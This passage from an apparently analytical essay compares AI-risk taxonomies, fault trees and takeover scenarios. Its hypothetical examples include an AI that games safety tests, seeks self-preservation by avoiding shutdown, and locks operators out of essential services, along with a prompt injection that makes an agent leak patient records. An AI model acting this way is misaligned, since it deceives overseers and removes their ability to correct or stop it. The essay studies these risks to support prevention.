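Short stories illustrate several of the types. In the Type 2 story, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet. In the Type 3 story, an email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and after some years much of the population has become distrustful. In the Type 4 story, a company gains users by causing them problems that only its products solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy.

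Every question in Critch and Russell's taxonomy has a branch for each answer, so every harm gets a type. They admit that this proves little, since asking whether the day of the month is a prime number would also produce a complete classification. But they criticise Yampolskiy's matrix as incomplete because it presumes that an AI's creators share a single intention. The criticism is largely fair. Yampolskiy mentions AIs that are safe alone and dangerous as a group, but he files them under AI that goes wrong independently, where a reader can't see that several companies built them for different purposes.

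Gradual disempowerment, which had no cell in Yampolskiy's matrix, is a central case in the decision tree and belongs in Type 1. In one such story, Critch and Russell's "Production Web", companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. Companies that keep human managers can't match the prices of those that don't, so nearly all of them automate or close. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then trade mainly with each other, until they need nothing from people. At first life improves almost everywhere. By the time people agree that the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down easily.

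The classification also suggests a remedy. Auditing any single company would not reveal the fault, so Critch and Russell want institutions that monitor how automated systems interact across the economy and check whether people could still shut them down.

Type 4 restores the distinction between foreseeing harm and wanting it, which the Repository's definition of intent removed. A company that foresees widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit is a Type 4 case, while one that wants the harm is Type 5.

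The main drawback is that only the creators' expectations count. A treacherous turn is Type 3 if the developers thought their system was safe, and the tree has no place to record that the AI planned it. It becomes Type 4 if they expected a substantial risk and went ahead. That could apply to quite a few developers, since leading AI executives signed a public statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Type 4 label, "willful indifference", would be harsh for a company that took the risk seriously, spent heavily on safety and failed.

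Misuse by outsiders is also hard to classify. If a terrorist converts an ordinary delivery drone, its creators intended no harm, so the questions don't lead to Type 5, even though the discussion of Type 5 uses almost exactly this example. The tree also has no question about timing, so it can't help a company decide whether to act before or after release.

### Conditions that must hold together

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. Engineers have long used such trees for nuclear power plants.

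Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built one for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity, then causes a global catastrophe. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create an AI that can begin the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
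- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

If any of the six is missing, the catastrophe doesn't happen. Lower down there are many OR gates. The AI could lack safe goals because nobody tried to provide them, because the theory was wrong, because a programmer made a mistake, or because an adversary interfered. Malice and error are therefore alternative routes to the same failure, and preventing one doesn't prevent the other. Knowing this is more useful for planning than arguing about which is the greater danger.

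A smaller tree shows the arithmetic. All the probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it already hold.

- Training leaves an AI with a harmful goal: 0.20
- Safety tests miss the goal: 0.50
- The AI gains control of essential services: 0.40
- Operators can't switch it off in time: 0.50

The third condition is an OR gate, so either of two routes can satisfy it. Customers might hand over control (probability 0.25), or the AI might break in (0.20). If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.40. The chance of a takeover is then 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%.

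An off switch that always worked in time would reduce this risk to zero, even if the developers never learned to prevent harmful goals. Persuading customers to keep control for themselves would only halve it, to 1%, because the AI could still break in. A matrix can't represent this difference. It would put the harmful goal under "human, unintentional, pre-deployment" and the break-in under "AI, intentional, post-deployment", without showing that the break-in matters only if the goal is already there. Counting entries can also mislead. If a disaster required four conditions, they would appear as four entries in a database and look more dangerous than a single entry, although each extra condition makes the disaster less likely.

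*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, notes that fault trees can also identify critical failure pathways without probabilities. These pathways are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the disaster. The small tree has two minimal cut sets, one for each way of gaining control. Both include the harmful goal, the missed test and the failed off switch, so a safety team with little money should probably start with those three.

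The same paper describes event trees, which run forwards from a first event through the successes and failures that follow. An event tree for the small example might start when the AI first locks somebody out, then branch on whether an alarm sounds, whether staff respond and whether manual controls work. Event trees are more useful than fault trees for emergency planning, but less useful for prevention.

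The results depend on the quality of the structure and the numbers. An AI that is clever enough to hide its goal during tests may also be good at avoiding shutdown. If the chance that operators fail to stop it were 0.90 instead of 0.50, the total would rise from 2% to 3.6%. Splitting a disaster into more conditions can also easily make it look unlikely. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each give a total of about 11%, and the reader may not notice that the estimate omits other routes to the same outcome.

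Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they consider many of them highly uncertain. They are also unsure about some of the gates, which they mark "AND/OR?", and the choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. One of these gates concerns the safety measures that developers build in at the start and those they take while the AI is improving itself. Suppose that each kind has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other. If either kind is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, safety fails only when both fail, which has a 9% chance. That chance rises to 51% if both kinds are needed, because then a single failure is enough.

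Gates are also easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if confinement of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. Only the second version fits their definition, since an AI that improves itself but remains confined has gained no power over humanity.

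Their tree doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, which can happen without self-improving AI or a sudden seizure of power. They also assume, for the model's purposes, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who disagrees would need a tree with a different top event.

### Different takeovers in the same cell

Two takeovers can have the same causal codes and still call for quite different precautions. Three variables separate many of the scenarios that people discuss:

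- **Speed:** whether AI abilities jump within days or months, or grow over years.
- **Number:** whether one AI system takes over or many do.
- **Goals:** what the systems want, and how they came to want it.

The last variable needs two technical terms. In *outer misalignment*, developers train an AI towards a badly chosen target, such as maximum production, and the AI adopts it. In *inner misalignment*, the AI picks up a different goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown, perhaps because pursuing that goal helped it score well.

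Suppose a manufacturer sells an AI trained to maximise production. One weekend it finds a way to improve itself, becomes far more capable than any person, and seizes the world's factories. Now suppose instead that thousands of AI systems take over the running of companies, courts and police forces over twenty years. Many have learned to value staying switched on, so they obey people as long as disobedience would get them shut down. Then a war breaks out, a few systems stop taking orders, others join them, and nobody can restore control.

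| | The weekend takeover | The twenty-year takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Repository codes | AI, intentional, post-deployment | AI, intentional, post-deployment |
| Speed | Sudden | Slow |
| Number | One | Many |
| Goals | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |

In the sudden case, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the developers did before the weekend. Barrett and Baum make the same point about rapid self-improvement, which leaves people no chance to adjust the AI once it begins. In the slow case, people have years to notice small failures and change course. But if developers correct only the misbehaviour they can see, the systems that remain in use may be those that hide it best.

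How the AI's goals went wrong probably matters less in a sudden takeover, since the AI would seize power either way, but it could matter more in a slow one. Systems trained to make official statistics look good have a reason to keep people satisfied until they can control the statistics. Systems with an unrelated goal only need to make sure people can't take back control, which they might manage sooner.

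Other variables are also useful for planning, including how strongly competition pushes companies to deploy risky systems, whether the AIs cooperate with each other, and what makes a takeover irreversible. They are hard to determine for an event that hasn't happened, and they are of little use for classifying fraud or biased hiring.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, describes six catastrophic risks using a broader set of dimensions. It keeps entity and intent, drops timing, and adds five questions: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the causal path is linear, whether outsiders bear the harm, and whether the harm is direct or indirect. It classifies sudden loss of control as a linear path with a single agent and gradual loss of control as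 a non-linear path with many agents.

Each answer comes with suggested measures, such as checking customers when the risk is intentional and mapping how agents interact when the risk involves several of them. Chin also traces one example pathway for each risk, which shows where those measures could apply. For gradual loss of control, the pathway runs from generally capable AI to the displacement of human workers and then to the loss of human autonomy. Most remedies have to come late in this pathway, because people want capable AI and are unlikely to give it up.

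Asking more questions doesn't remove the need for an "other" category, however. In the paper's summary table, the entity is "variable" for four of the six risks. For gradual loss of control, two answers are "variable" in the text but definite in the table, so even a single author coding six risks can classify the same one in two ways.

### Agents and severity

Some recent frameworks cover what the causal questions leave out about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. *AgentDoG* (2026) classifies an agent's risks by their source, by what the agent does wrong, and by the real-world harm. As an example of a common confusion, it gives a list that treats "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access" as the same kind of item. Prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads, is a source of risk, while unauthorized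 access is something the agent then does. If a hidden instruction on a web page causes an agent to open private files, and a patient's records leak as a result, the three classifications together describe the whole sequence, while one cell of the Repository would cover only part of it.

*Astra* makes a similar distinction for a single harm. When somebody uses an AI to make a malicious fake video, the harm appears in use, but the framework places the root cause in design, because the system lacked safeguards. It counts a risk as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably remove it. This test is easy to apply and points to something a developer can do, but it covers almost any misuse, since a new version could refuse every request.

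*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents' actions. A privacy harm, for example, might be a draft email that someone can still delete or an irreversible disclosure to outsiders.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds severity ratings to the Repository's own categories. It is a Delphi study, a method that usually collects expert judgements over several rounds. The 272 experts rated all 24 subdomains on a scale that covers physical, financial, psychological and societal harm. The study also asked how severe each risk would be with "pragmatic mitigations in place", so readers can compare risks that experts think can be reduced with those they think would stay severe. The ratings are opinions, and the study deliberately described the mitigations only briefly. Pilot testing suggested that experts took the phrase to mean realistic near-term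 measures, but they could still have had different measures in mind.

### Coding link by link

The following procedure is a new proposal, not a published method. It applies the Repository's three questions to each event in a chain.

1. Write out the chain from the earliest relevant decision to the harm, with one act or failure on each line.
2. Code entity, intent and timing for every link, so that nobody has to choose a main cause.
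3. Name the person, organisation or AI whose goal the intent code refers to.
4. State what counts as deployment, and whether internal use does.
5. Where two answers apply to a link, record both. Use "unknown" for missing information, and keep "other" for causes such as a cosmic ray.
6. Record the severity of the final harm separately, including whether anyone can reverse it.
7. Have two people code the links independently, and report their kappa before they settle disagreements.

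Two coders should agree on the chain before the last step, or they will be coding different events and nobody can compare their answers.

The delivery AI that behaved well for two years and then locked everyone out is a good test case. Here, deployment begins when customers outside the company first use the system.

| Link | Entity | Intent, and whose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company rewards fast deliveries, which leaves the AI with the goal of control | Human | Unintentional (company) | Pre-deployment |
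| The AI recognises the safety tests and behaves well in them | AI | Intentional (AI) | Pre-deployment |
| The company trusts the results and approves the release | Human | Unintentional (company) | Pre-deployment |
| Customers let the AI run ports, warehouses and power scheduling | Human | Unintentional (customers) | Post-deployment |
| The AI locks the operators out | AI | Intentional (AI) | Post-deployment |
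| The operators have no manual controls, and the AI blocks their attempts to get back in | Human and AI | Unintentional (operators), intentional (AI) | Post-deployment |

The severity is catastrophic, and nobody can reverse it.

The usual code for a treacherous turn, "AI, intentional, post-deployment", fully describes only the fifth link. People contributed to four of the six links, and three came before release. The company could have chosen a different reward or doubted the test results, and the customers could have kept manual controls. Most of these links also work like the conditions of an AND gate. Without the customers' trust, for example, the AI would have had to break into the power system, and the attempt might have failed or attracted attention.

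A second coder might instead record "AI" for the first link, because the AI acquired the goal. She might also call the fourth link intentional if the customers had read a warning that the AI could turn against them. Either disagreement would concern only one line of the table, so the coders could settle it without revisiting the others.

The procedure takes much longer than ordinary coding. A scenario with six links, three questions and two coders requires 36 decisions instead of three. Coding all 1,480 risks that Slattery and colleagues had coded by March 2026 would take about 53,000 decisions instead of about 4,400, and many entries are too short to contain a chain. The procedure is better suited to a few severe scenarios, or to incidents with detailed public reports. To keep their results comparable with the Repository's totals, coders can mark the link that the source presents as the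 main cause and count only that one.
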